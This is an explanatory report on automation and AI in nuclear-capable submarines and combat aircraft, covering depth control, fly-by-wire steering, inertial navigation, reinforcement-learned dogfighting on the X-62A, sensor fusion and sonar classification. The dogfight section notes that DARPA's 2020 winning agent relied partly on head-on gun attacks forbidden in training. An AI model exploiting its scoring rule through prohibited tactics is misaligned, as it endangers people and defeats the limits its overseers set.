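# AI on nuclear-capable submarines, bombers and combat aircraft, and the human control kept in nuclear missions

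## Steering and navigation

A submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles (an SSBN) spends its patrol under water, moving slowly for most of it. The crew must hold the depth and heading that an officer has ordered and keep track of the boat's position without coming up for a satellite fix. Computers do much of this work on the newest boats. As far as is publicly known, their software is automation, which follows rules its designers wrote. AI usually means machine learning, software whose behaviour engineers fit to data, though broader definitions include other programs that recognise, predict, plan or choose. Machine learning has gone further in aircraft, where it has flown a modified F-16 fighter through mock dogfights.

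### How a boat holds its depth

A submarine can hold its depth through what engineers call a control loop, a repeated cycle of measurement and correction. Suppose an officer orders a depth of 100 metres. A sensor measures the water pressure outside the hull, which rises by about one atmosphere every ten metres, and gives a depth of 94 metres. The boat is six metres too shallow, and this difference is the error. A person or machine then turns the error into a command. The command may tilt the hydroplanes, the wing-like fins near the bow and at the stern, so that the moving boat noses down, or it may let water into a tank to make the boat heavier. The boat sinks a little and the sensor measures again. If the depth is now 96 metres, the error is four metres and the next command is gentler. The cycle repeats for as long as the order stands, several times a second if a computer runs it.

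A command in simple proportion to the error would work badly on anything so heavy, because the boat keeps sinking after the planes return to level and overshoots. The usual textbook remedy adds two terms:

command = P × error + I × (error added up over time) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

Designers choose the numbers P, I and D. The D term eases the planes back while the boat is still approaching its set depth. The I term corrects a small, persistent error, such as when the boat enters fresher, lighter water and stays two metres too deep. It adds up the error over time until the command is large enough to remove it. Navies do not publish their formulas, which are surely more elaborate, but any depth-keeping system has to solve these problems.

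Holding a submarine at a steady depth is difficult. As the boat descends, water pressure compresses the hull, which then displaces less water and loses buoyancy, so a boat that has begun to sink tends to keep sinking. The hydroplanes are also less effective at low speed because their force grows with the square of the speed. At half speed they produce a quarter of the force, and at a standstill almost none. A hovering boat therefore has to rely on pumping water in and out of its tanks, which is slow.

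A control loop can fail at any stage. A faulty pressure sensor produces a false depth error, so the controller steers accurately to the wrong depth. A jammed stern plane leaves the submarine out of control even when the command is correct. At 20 knots with the bow 20 degrees down, a submarine descends about 100 metres in half a minute. Automatic recovery from such dangers is a separate function with its own rules. The order itself may also be wrong, and precise steering cannot correct it.

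For most of the history of submarines, people controlled course and depth themselves. StrategyPage's *Submarines* (2003) lists the four crew members who drove an American boat. A helmsman steered left and right, a planesman steered up and down, and the chief of the watch managed the water in the tanks. The diving officer supervised the other three and compared the boat's actual depth with the depth ordered.

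### Britain's change from hand steering to fly-by-wire

Planesmen steer Britain's current SSBNs, the four Vanguard-class boats, by hand with control sticks like those of an aircraft, according to the Royal Navy's April 2021 announcement *Dreadnought-class submarines to get 'fly-by-wire' technology*. The Navy calls the job demanding, particularly keeping a 16,000-tonne submarine level.

The four Dreadnought-class submarines that will replace Britain's Vanguard class are to have a system called Active Vehicle Control Management. BAE Systems' *Flight control technology set to dive underwater for marine mobility* (2021) explains that BAE is adapting the system from aircraft fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer turns the operator's command into movements of the control surfaces. The company's engineers in Rochester are developing electronics to control heading, pitch, depth and buoyancy,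 among other things.

Putting those four under one system makes engineering sense because each disturbs the others. Pumping water into a forward tank makes the boat heavier and tips the bow down, and a boat with its bow down and its propulsor turning goes deeper. Planesmen learn to anticipate these effects by feel, but a computer can calculate them together and spread a correction over the planes and the tanks.

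The published evidence does not show that Dreadnought is a case of AI steering a nuclear-armed submarine. The Royal Navy's account is an official statement and BAE's is a manufacturer's claim, and they agree because they describe the same contract in nearly the same words. Neither mentions machine learning, and none of the listed functions requires it. Airliners have flown by wire since the 1980s using rules that engineers wrote and checked. The Navy writes that computers "replace the manual input from operators", which could suggest that the submarine has no helmsman. In aircraft fly-by-wire, however, a person still gives the order and the computer takes over the hand movements.

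Those accounts also date from the start of the work and describe what the system should do. BAE promises "the highest levels of safety and reliability", comparable with modern air transport, but this is untested at sea because the class has yet to sail. The two announcements leave out how many people will sit at the controls, what manual backup they will have, and what happens if the computers disagree.

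### What other navies have made public

The best-documented fly-by-wire submarine is the US Navy's Virginia class, which is an attack boat, not an SSBN. It carries torpedoes and conventional cruise missiles, though the Navy plans to give it a nuclear-armed cruise missile in the 2030s. The National Interest's *The Navy's Virginia-Class Submarines Now Have a New Mission* cites Navy programme managers who say that the operator orders a depth and a speed, and software moves the diving planes and rudder to keep them. Sailors on the older Los Angeles class worked hydraulic controls by hand. According to an account from the Naval Submarine League, an association of submariners and their suppliers, the Virginia's pilot steers with a joystick like an F-16's, and a single station combines the steering and ballast panels.

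According to a description published by the Federation of American Scientists, redundant electronic data buses (duplicate signal lines) and a fault-tolerant set of processors connect the submarine's joystick to its fins. In such an arrangement, several processors usually work on the same problem, so the system can disregard one whose answer differs. This protects the boat against a broken component, but much less against a mistake in a program that all the processors share or a false reading that reaches all of them.

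Sources differ on how many people the change saved. The Naval Submarine League reports a reduction from four watchstanders to two, which matches StrategyPage's list, while *Putting the Man Back in the Loop* (Hamburger, Miskimens and Truver, 2010) says a pilot and co-pilot do the work of five. The article also gives the only operational result for any of these systems. On her first deployment, in 2008, USS Hawaii supported nine special-operations missions, held her depth within a strict band and hovered for 35 hours in a difficult sea, more than the Navy had required. The assessment comes from the boat's captain, and two of the article's three authors held senior posts in the Navy's engineering and submarine programmes, so it is hardly independent. The 35 hours is still a respectable result, because hovering is the hard case for a depth controller.

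Writers on military AI would describe the Virginia-class pilot as "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by itself while the pilot watches and can stop it. A pilot "in the loop" would have to approve every movement of the diving planes, which nobody could do several times a second. On a missile submarine, the same arrangement would let software keep depth and heading but give it no part in a decision to fire.

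Good steering also does not help a crew that has missed something outside the hull. In January 2007, the attack submarine USS Newport News collided with a merchant ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Critical members of the crew did not detect the deep-draught ship coming up from astern in shallow water until it was too late. Hamburger and her co-authors, who cite the collision, see a pattern in the Navy's worst accidents, in which the important information is often on board but does not reach the people who need it. They suggest a modest remedy, an algorithm that picks out critical data and prompts an operator to look at it.

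The official record has much less on steering for the Columbia class, the next American SSBN. In *Columbia-Class Submarine*, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation lists communications, sonar, the tactical control system and internal networks as components that the Navy is taking from other classes to cut cost and risk, but does not list steering. The document puts the first patrol in fiscal year 2030 and finds the data insufficient to judge how effective the boat will be. An unofficial web page, *Columbia Class*, says the boat has fully digital fly-by-wire control in place of the hydraulic and mechanical system on the Ohio class, the current American SSBNs. This is plausible because the same shipbuilders already put such a system into the Virginia class, but an unofficial page does not prove it.

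The shape of the Columbia class's stern also hints at computer-controlled steering. The Ohio and Virginia classes have stern fins in a cross, while Columbia's form an X. The Royal Australian Air Force notes that an X generates more manoeuvring force, so the fins can be smaller and create less drag. On a cross-shaped stern, the horizontal fins control pitch and the vertical ones control heading. On an X, each fin affects both, so all four must move in the right proportions to make a level turn. A computer is the natural way to calculate those proportions, though navies sailed X-sterned submarines before digital control existed.

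France's attack submarine Suffren also has an X stern. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Réception du Suffren* (2020) claims that it has the most automated centralised control ever installed on a submarine. From two control stations, the crew can remotely run the reactor, propulsion, electricity, diving safety, auxiliary systems and stability. The ministry says its engineers tested manoeuvrability and diving safety with a scale model on a lake for 75 weeks, then compared instrument data from Suffren's real dives with their computer model of how the submarine should move. The procurement agency's aeronautical centre contributed work that included dependability audits of software, and Britain turned to the aircraft industry for the same skills.

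Naval News' *World's Newest Class of Nuclear Attack Submarine* describes a 2021 visit to the French submarine Suffren. The reporter found hand-turned valve wheels, knobs and pressure gauges almost everywhere, having expected a fully digital boat. The crew said these were there for safety and that an all-digital submarine was unlikely any time soon. Helmsmen, one of them 19 years old, steer Suffren with two joysticks. Whether France's next SSBNs will have the same arrangement can only be inferred. There is little public material on how French missile submarines are steered, and it is old. It includes Boivin (1984), *Etude analytique du système de commande des barres de plongée de SNLE*, a 55-page naval-academy study of their hydroplane controls.

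Russian engineers have worked on automating submarine control for decades without revealing how a particular boat steers. Volik, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, wrote *Automation of submarine control* (1999). The institute's product description, *Управление техническими средствами корабля* ("Control of a Ship's Technical Systems"), covers systems that keep power plants, electricity supplies and damage-control equipment running on submarines and ships, and that must have the highest degree of fault tolerance. Because these systems control machinery, the description supports no conclusion about AI or depth keeping on the Borei-class SSBNs that Russia now sends on patrol.

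The fullest open survey of China and India is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. She notes that Chinese discussions of AI do not mention the JL-2 and JL-3, the missiles China's submarines carry, and her naval examples are uncrewed vessels. There is no public documentation of how Chinese SSBNs steer.

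India appears more often in writing about AI aboard nuclear submarines because of one system, the Integrated Platform Management System. It combines the controls for propulsion, electricity, auxiliary machinery and damage control, and gives the crew live data and diagnostics. Saalman writes that the Indian Navy "is thought to be" incorporating AI into this system for its next warships, including nuclear vessels, citing a 2023 paper by two analysts at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. In her executive summary, she drops the hedge and writes that the Navy "factors AI into" the system. The cautious wording is more accurate because the claim is an analyst's inference. It is also unclear whether "nuclear vessels" means missile submarines, and steering is not among the system's listed functions. If the system uses machine learning, it is most likely in the diagnostics,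 for example to warn of a failing pump.

### Finding a position without satellites

Seawater absorbs navigation satellite signals within centimetres. To receive them, a submarine has to raise an antenna to the surface, where someone may see it. An SSBN must stay hidden, so it relies mainly on inertial navigation, which neither needs outside signals nor sends any. Accelerometers measure changes in the boat's speed, and gyroscopes track the direction of each change. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get distance travelled.

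Inertial navigation adds up successive measurements, so their errors accumulate too. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, then after a time t the computed velocity is wrong by b × t and the position by ½ × b × t². An accelerometer error of one millionth of the Earth's gravity produces a position error of about 65 metres after an hour and 37 kilometres after a day.

In real systems, gravity limits this error. Because the Earth is round, an error in the computed position also tilts the computed direction of "down" away from the true one. The horizontal accelerometers then pick up a small part of gravity, which pulls the estimate back toward the true position. The error oscillates with a period of about 84 minutes, an effect called Schuler tuning, and the faulty accelerometer in the example never puts the position off by more than about 13 metres.

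Gyroscope errors get no such correction. A drifting gyroscope slowly turns the frame in which the computer measures direction, and each degree of turn corresponds to 60 nautical miles on the Earth's surface. As a rough rule, a drift of 0.0001 degrees an hour adds about 11 metres of position error every hour, or some 270 metres a day and about ten nautical miles over a 70-day patrol. How long a submarine can go without checking its position therefore depends largely on its gyroscope.

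The French company Safran claims that the error of its *Black-Onyx™ Inertial Navigation System* range runs from one nautical mile in 4 hours for the simplest version to less than one nautical mile in 360 hours, or fifteen days, for the best. It does not tie these figures to a particular submarine. Safran does supply France's ballistic missile submarines, and in January 2017 it announced that it would build an improved navigation system for the Triomphant class, according to Navy Recognition's *Safran to develop improved navigation system for French Navy's Triomphant class SSBNs* (2017). The existing system uses laser gyroscopes, and Safran described it as the first to do without the electrically suspended spinning spheres that strategic submarines had traditionally relied on.

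Even good gyroscopes drift, so the crew occasionally needs to check them against a fixed reference. Stars are the oldest choice. Their directions are known very precisely, so if a telescope has to point slightly off the predicted direction to find a star, the difference shows how far the gyroscopes have drifted. A submerged submarine cannot sight stars, but the American and British Trident II missile manoeuvres after its boost phase so that a celestial system can take a sighting and update the inertial guidance. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with Trident, and the star sighting does not need it, because the geometry is worked out by rules.

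A submarine can also use the shape of the seabed to correct its position. It measures the depth of water beneath it along its track, and a computer finds where that profile best matches a stored chart. The difference between that position and the inertial one is the correction. Suffren's captain told Naval News in 2021 that the French Navy was working on a technology of this kind, and he showed the reporter a three-dimensional picture of the sea floor. The method helps a boat that must stay submerged too long to recalibrate its inertial system, but, as Naval News pointed out, it works only where the seabed is well charted. It would also fail over a flat, featureless plain, and a conventional echo sounder emits sound that could reveal the boat.

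A submarine can also find its position by gravity matching, without emitting a signal. The Earth's pull varies by a few parts in a hundred thousand over seamounts, trenches and dense rock. An instrument on board records these variations, and a computer compares them with a gravity map. Because an accelerometer measures gravity and the boat's acceleration together, the boat's heaving must be filtered out first. The map also helps correct the inertial navigation system, which would otherwise register a slight sideways tilt in local gravity as motion.

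Any of these checks can introduce errors as well as correct them. Two stretches of seabed may look alike, and a high-confidence match with the wrong one would replace a slightly inaccurate position with a much worse one. Designers guard against this by comparing each correction with the expected drift. If the inertial system should be within one mile after ten days, an eight-mile correction deserves scrutiny before anyone accepts it.

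Learned methods have entered underwater navigation through small uncrewed research vehicles. University groups have trained neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most current machine learning, to estimate a vehicle's speed when its downward-looking sonar loses some of its beams. Others have trained depth controllers in simulation. This work doesn't show that any SSBN uses such a method, and nothing in the French captain's description suggests that the seabed matching involves learning. A navy has sensible reasons to be slow to adopt these methods, since a network learns from examples, and there are few examples of a missile submarine losing its position in an unusual way deep into a long patrol.

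### Learned control in the air

With aircraft, by contrast, the United States has gone beyond written rules and let a machine-learned program fly. It could do this because simulators of fighter combat are good, flights are short, and a pilot can sit in the cockpit and take over.

The method is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, controls a simulated aircraft, at first more or less at random. Many times a second it receives numbers that describe the situation, such as its own speed, height and attitude and the position of the opponent. It answers with movements of the stick and throttle, the simulator works out what happens next, and a scoring rule that the designers wrote issues a reward. The agent might earn a point for every second behind the opponent within gun range and lose a hundred for hitting the ground. Training aims to make the total as large as possible:

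total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is slightly below one, so earlier rewards count for more than later ones. After each batch of simulated fights, an algorithm adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that the agent is more likely to repeat moves that earned more reward than expected. Over a very large number of repetitions, the agent develops tactics that no one programmed.

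A trained network is harder to understand and verify than the submarine's depth controller. An engineer chooses the controller's few numbers, can say what each one does, and can often prove that the boat will settle at its depth. A trained network has thousands or millions of weights that mean nothing individually, and its designers learn what it does mainly by trying it. Training also pushes the network toward exactly what the scoring rule rewards. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held a simulated contest in which an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The agent also received perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real cockpit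 provides.

Moving an agent from a simulator to a real jet is difficult because every simulator is slightly wrong. Real air is rougher, sensors are noisier, and the controls respond a fraction later than the model predicts. The agent may have learned tactics that depend on those errors. Developers therefore vary the simulated aircraft's weight, drag and delays between training fights, so that only tactics that work despite these changes earn much reward. They then run the agent on the actual flight computers on the ground, set fixed limits on height, distance and load, and fly it in small steps. Where the jet behaves differently from the simulator, they correct the simulator and train the agent again.

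The X-62A VISTA took this step. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16D that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. The Air Force had long used it as a flying simulator, in which an extra computer between the stick and the normal flight controls can make the jet handle like a different aircraft. This setup also makes it convenient for running an agent. Safety pilots on board can disconnect the experimental software, and the aircraft then flies as an F-16 again.

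DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI agents had flown the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, in what it called the first such dogfight in the air. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but DARPA said they did not have to during the dogfights. The programme had involved 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A. Saalman, quoting press accounts, says that on his flight it exceeded 550 miles an hour and came within 1,000 feet of another F-16.

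This official account describes a real success, in which an agent trained in simulation controlled a fighter at close quarters without breaking the safety rules badly enough for a pilot to intervene. DARPA did not publish who won, so the account does not show how well the agent fought. Twenty-one flights are also very few for software on which lives depend. Changing 100,000 lines of code over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, suits an experiment far better than an aircraft whose every alteration must pass a nuclear safety review.

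The follow-on programme, VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Ops Models), takes its name from "Viper", the pilots' name for the F-16. It is meant to turn ordinary F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida into test beds for increasingly autonomous flight, whereas the X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft. The first three F-16s arrived for modification in April 2024. A pilot stays on board to monitor and govern the software. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, who commanded a test squadron at Eglin, described this as "human-on-the-loop" testing. Saalman's survey, published in February 2026, still describes the integration of AI into these aircraft as a future step, based on Air Force statements from 2023 and 2024, and contains no flight results. A related project at Eglin, the Fast Open X-Platform, is meant to let engineers install new applications on an aircraft without changing the manufacturer's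 code.

The X-62A and the VENOM jets are test aircraft derived from the F-16, a dual-capable type that can carry out both nuclear and conventional missions. The United States and some of its allies have certified F-16s to carry nuclear bombs, but certification applies to particular aircraft, equipment and units. Nothing public suggests that a jet flown by a learning agent has been certified or that anyone is about to seek certification for one. Saalman calls the X-62A and the F-22 "technically nuclear-capable", which is doubtful for both aircraft because the X-62A is an experimental airframe and the F-22 has no declared nuclear role.

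Her wider observation, that the United States is testing uncrewed systems together with nuclear platforms and "even potentially for future nuclear missions", has more support. Air Force AI agents have also flown the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft, in formation with the F-15E, which does have a nuclear role, and uncrewed escorts of this kind could one day accompany a crewed bomber or fighter. The nuclear mission is her inference, though, and none of the Air Force statements she cites about the X-62A, VENOM or the Valkyrie assigns them one.

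## Combining sensor data

The agent that won DARPA's simulated dogfights in 2020 always had its opponent's exact position, but a real crew has to estimate it from several imperfect sensors. Radar measures distance well, but its pulses reveal the aircraft that sends them. An infrared camera avoids this because it sends out nothing, though it gives only a direction. A submarine's passive sonar, which picks up sound without emitting any, can detect a ship far beyond the range of a periscope, but someone then has to work out what kind of ship it is. Data fusion combines these readings into one estimate of what is where. An SSBN's crew needs that estimate to judge whether another submarine is following, and a bomber's crew needs it to stay clear of air defences.

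Most sensor fusion uses statistical methods that engineers developed decades ago. Machine learning is used mainly to identify objects.

### From a detection to a symbol

A sensor's output is mostly noise, so the software declares a detection only when the signal rises above a threshold. Suppose a radar examines a million patches of sky in each sweep. If noise alone crosses the threshold in one patch out of a million, the crew gets about one false detection per sweep. Lowering the threshold lets the radar detect fainter aircraft, but if noise then crosses it in one patch out of 100,000, the crew gets about ten.

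Next the software must match each report to an object. It predicts the current position of each object it already tracks and draws a region, called a gate, around each prediction. The gate is wider when the prediction is less certain. A report inside one gate updates that object's track, and a report outside every gate may start a new track. When a report falls inside two gates, the simplest rule assigns it to the nearer prediction. A more careful method, multiple-hypothesis tracking, keeps several possible matchings and drops the unlikely ones as more reports arrive.

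Errors in matching sensor reports can make one aircraft appear as two symbols, merge two aircraft into one, or attach a correct report to the wrong object. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation concluded that the ship had probably picked up a military identification code from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and that an operator had attached it to the airliner.

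Once the reports are matched, the software estimates the object's position and velocity. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which weighs its own prediction against the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error, squared) and R is the variance of the measurement. Say the filter predicts that an aircraft is 10.0 kilometres away, with a typical error of 300 metres, and the radar measures 10.4 kilometres, with a typical error of 100 metres. K is 0.9, so the estimate moves nine-tenths of the way to the measurement, to 10.36 kilometres. Its typical error drops to about 95 metres, slightly less than the radar's.

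Passive sonar makes this step much harder because it gives only a bearing. To a stationary submarine, a ship 5 kilometres away crossing at 5 knots and a ship 20 kilometres away crossing at 20 knots look the same, since their bearings change at the same rate. The crew can tell them apart by altering course or speed and watching how the bearings change. If the submarine moves at 4 knots in the same direction as the ships, the nearer ship's bearing changes only a quarter as fast as the farther one's. Until the crew has manoeuvred like this, any range on the display is a guess.

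Identifying an object means estimating whose it is, what class it belongs to and, if possible, its exact type. The evidence may be a radar's pulse pattern, the beat of a propeller, a speed no airliner could reach, or a coded reply to an identification signal. When there are several objects, their identifications also depend on one another. Suppose a crew knows that one of two tracks is a friendly patrol aircraft and the other is an intruder. If the evidence favours track A as the friendly one by three to one, there is a 75% probability that track B is the intruder, even without any sensor data on B's identity. *Joint Identification of Multiple Tracked Targets* (Schaub, 2017) derives a method that accounts for such links and shows that identifying each track separately gives a worse answer. However, linking the identifications also means that a mistake about A becomes a mistake about B.

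At the end of all this, the software draws a symbol whose shape and colour stand for the object's type and allegiance.

### How much an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the proper way to change a belief when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of an alarm if the contact is hostile ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not

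In an invented example, one sonar contact in 1,000 is a hostile submarine, and the rest are merchant ships, trawlers and whales. A classifier catches 99% of the hostile submarines and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Before an alarm, the odds that a contact is a hostile submarine are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. The odds are then 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%.

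Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 of 100,000 contacts are hostile, the classifier flags 99 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, so about ten in every eleven are false, even though a maker could truthfully advertise the classifier as 99% accurate.

If a second sensor of equal quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to about 9.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. If the second sensor shares the first one's fault and so repeats every alarm, right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 9%.

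Real sensors lie between those extremes. A merchant ship's damaged propeller, for example, might trigger a false alarm in both. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as common causes make the second sensor repeat more of the first one's false alarms.

| First sensor's false alarms that the second repeats from a common cause | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
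| One in ten | 47% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

The software may not account for the common cause. If its designers assumed independence, it will report 91% in every row.

The reliability of an alarm depends as much on how rare the target is as on how good the sensor is. In waters where one contact in 20 is a hostile submarine, the single classifier's alarms would be right about 84% of the time. A threshold that suits one place and time can be badly wrong in another. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard, after its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found the software's criteria much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they should have reflected the threat Iraq posed.

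### Sorting sound in a submarine

Passive sonar uses arrays of underwater microphones. A computer adds their signals with small delays so that it can listen in one direction at a time, then splits the sound into frequencies. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces ten beats a second, and pumps and generators add steady tones. Trained analysts, known in the French Navy as "golden ears", recognise vessels from these patterns.

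A learned classifier works on the same sound data. Engineers cut recordings into pieces of a few seconds and turn each piece into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. They label each picture with the vessel that made the sound. A neural network assigns scores to the possible labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the correct label usually scores highest. On board, the network scores spectrograms of new sound and returns, say, 0.7 for a tanker, 0.2 for a trawler and 0.1 for a submarine.

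Those scores look like probabilities, but they depend on the mix of examples in the training set. Suppose engineers train a network on equal numbers of submarines and other vessels, and it scores a new contact as 90% "submarine". If the score is otherwise well calibrated, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. In waters where one contact in 1,000 is a submarine, the probability that this contact is a submarine is just under 1%. Someone needs to make that correction before the crew sees the score.

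Recordings of rival submarines are scarce because the boats are built to be quiet and avoid detection on patrol. Navies keep the recordings they have secret. A submarine also sounds different at different speeds and depths, and the water changes the sound as it travels, so a handful of encounters covers few of the conditions a crew may meet. No recordings exist of a new class when it first sails. The recordings' labels may also be unreliable, since the crew that made a recording often had no way to confirm what it had heard.

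Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an assembled DeepShip, a public data set with about 47 hours of sound from 265 cargo ships, tankers, tugs and passenger ships off Canada's Pacific coast. A classifier can score well on these recordings without having been tested on submarines, the targets that matter most to a navy. Scores can also be misleading if recordings of the same ship appear in both the training and test data, because the network may have learned to recognize that ship rather than its type.

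Engineers can partly make up for the shortage of military recordings. They can simulate submarine noise, or train the network first on merchant ships and then adjust it with the few military recordings available. They can also train the software on ordinary traffic and have it report anything unfamiliar. This requires no recordings of enemy submarines, but an unusual fishing boat will also set off an alarm, and because enemy submarines are rare, most alarms are likely to be false.

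France has said the most about bringing such tools to sea. In May 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) presented work on AI to help the golden ears, with speakers from its procurement agency and CIRA, the Navy's acoustic centre in Toulon. According to Defense News' *France turns to AI for signals analysis in underwater acoustics war* (2024), CIRA was working with the company Preligens and expected to test the technology "onboard its submarines" by the end of that year, with operational use in 2025. "Its submarines" could mean France's SSBNs, its attack submarines or both.

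The project is a response to the growing volume of sound data. Theatrum Belli's *Dix ruptures technologiques pour préparer la marine française* reports that the data CIRA handles grew from about one terabyte in 2020 to nearly ten in 2024, and could exceed 100 by 2030. It adds that the tool, now a Safran.AI product after Safran bought Preligens, has been tested on submarines. This is a secondary account with no error rates, so it supports the claim that the trials took place but gives little indication of how well the software performed.

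A data scientist at the shipbuilder Naval Group describes similar work. He says he is designing an algorithm, built into the ship's system, that helps crews sort sounds from the most dangerous to the harmless. He says it is meant to relieve people of repetitive tasks, not to replace them. But the order determines what a tired analyst listens to first, and if the software puts a quiet submarine near the bottom of the list, the analyst may reach it late or never.

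French naval plans for AI go beyond sonar. *Stratégie d’intelligence artificielle pour la guerre navale* (2025), published in the French Navy's magazine Cols Bleus, sets the aim of gaining and keeping an information advantage. An illustrated feature in Cols Bleus (2025) describes on-board "data hubs" in which AI correlates signals from radars, sonars, drones, satellites and patrol aircraft, identifies missiles, aircraft and submarines, predicts their paths and proposes responses. This is an official statement of intent for naval warfare in general, and an SSBN on patrol could use only part of it because the boat receives messages but avoids transmitting.

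Another French tool has been reported only on submarines that carry no ballistic missiles. Naval News' *Safran upgrades submarines optronic masts with AI* (2025) reports Safran's claim that software on its periscope masts cleans up images, then detects, tracks and classifies what they show. The masts are on France's Suffren class, the Dutch Orka class and Scorpène-type boats. A mast that scans the whole horizon shows the crew what is on the surface without using radar, but the submarine has to come shallow enough to raise it.

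The US and British navies have been more open about hunting submarines from the air. In December 2023 the defence ministers of Australia, Britain and the United States announced common AI algorithms to process data from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that P-8A patrol aircraft drop. The US Navy has also invited small companies to propose machine-learning aids for its submarine sonar operators, but the invitation does not prove that any aid was installed on a submarine. If one did enter service on attack submarines, it could spread to the Columbia-class SSBN, which takes its sonar from other classes, though this is an inference from shared equipment. Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme, which the government set out in 2025, is a surveillance network that would link ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels through AI-assisted acoustic detection to find Russian submarines. Its announcement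 is not evidence of what the sonar on British missile submarines does.

Chinese universities publish many papers on recognising ships by their noise, including DeepShip. These papers show that China has the skills, but not whether any Chinese SSBN carries a learned classifier.

### How the F-35 builds its picture

Aircraft makers have described fusion in much more detail. The best account covers the dual-capable F-35A, which the United States certified in 2023 to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) explains how the aircraft's software works. Its four authors all worked for the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin.

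The F-35 has a radar, antennas that pick up others' transmissions, an infrared targeting camera, six more infrared cameras that together cover every direction, and a communications and identification system. It also receives tracks by datalink. One program handles objects in the air and another handles those on the surface, and both receive data on any object that could be either. Each program matches new data to existing tracks, updates each object's position and velocity, and estimates how accurate they are. It also assigns the object an allegiance, a class and a type, with a confidence for each.

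The software also manages the sensors. About once a second, it ranks the tracks, checks which ones lack an accurate position or a firm identity, and assigns a sensor to collect the missing data. Pilots of older fighters spent minutes adjusting the radar's tilt, gain and scan. Software that recognises objects and chooses sensor tasks counts as AI on a broad definition, but Lemons and colleagues describe estimation and rules and do not mention machine learning.

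Aviation Today (2018) reported an example from the sensor-fusion scientist Thomas Frey, in which 35 aircraft are flying near an F-35. The infrared sensor detects all 35 but gives only their directions. The antennas detect transmissions from 22, and six are within the radar's field of view. With reports from friendly forces added, the software can locate all 35 and identify which are hostile, giving a percentage confidence for each conclusion. The example describes what the designers want the software to do, and Frey gave no figure for how often its labels are right.

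The F-35's datalink rules address the independence problem by having each jet transmit only what its own sensors measured. If a jet sent its conclusion to another jet, which blended it into its own picture and sent the result back, the first jet would count its own conclusion as fresh evidence, and its confidence would rise with nothing new observed. Frey calls the information a jet receives from others "rumors", and the jet uses it in its own picture without passing it on. The rule does not help when two jets make the same error because they share a design.

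They do share the mission data file, which intelligence staff load before a flight and which describes the radars and other transmitters the aircraft may meet. If a transmitter is missing from the file, or has a new mode, the aircraft may detect it but fail to identify it. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026), the US Air Force collects unfamiliar signals from around the world, analyses them at its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and sends out new files. This process can take months for older aircraft, but only hours for a growing number of systems.

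Matching was difficult even for the F-35's designers. Lemons and colleagues call the large number of datalink tracks one of their largest challenges, because duplicates cluttered the display. The last few software versions of the development phase went largely into fixing this. They also report a 20-to-1 kill ratio from the 2017 Red Flag exercise, which they took from an aviation website. That ratio comes from an exercise and reflects stealth, pilots and tactics as well as fusion.

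The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has been less satisfied with recent versions. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal year 2025, describes instabilities in the mission systems that can force a pilot to reset them in flight, "which could have severe consequences during combat". Nobody knows how often this happens because the maintenance system cannot log the resets automatically and pilots under-report them. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against one software version, many of them about functions that had worked before, and the fleet received no new combat capability that year. These problems affect the mission software as a whole, and the review does not single out fusion, but a pilot who has to restart the mission systems still loses the fused picture.

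### Learned identification in flight

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown a machine-learning model inside the F-35's fusion system, in a project called Overwatch. During a flight from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the model resolved ambiguities among emitters (radars and radios) and put its own identification on the pilot's display. The company calls this a first for a tactical AI model. On the ground, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight.

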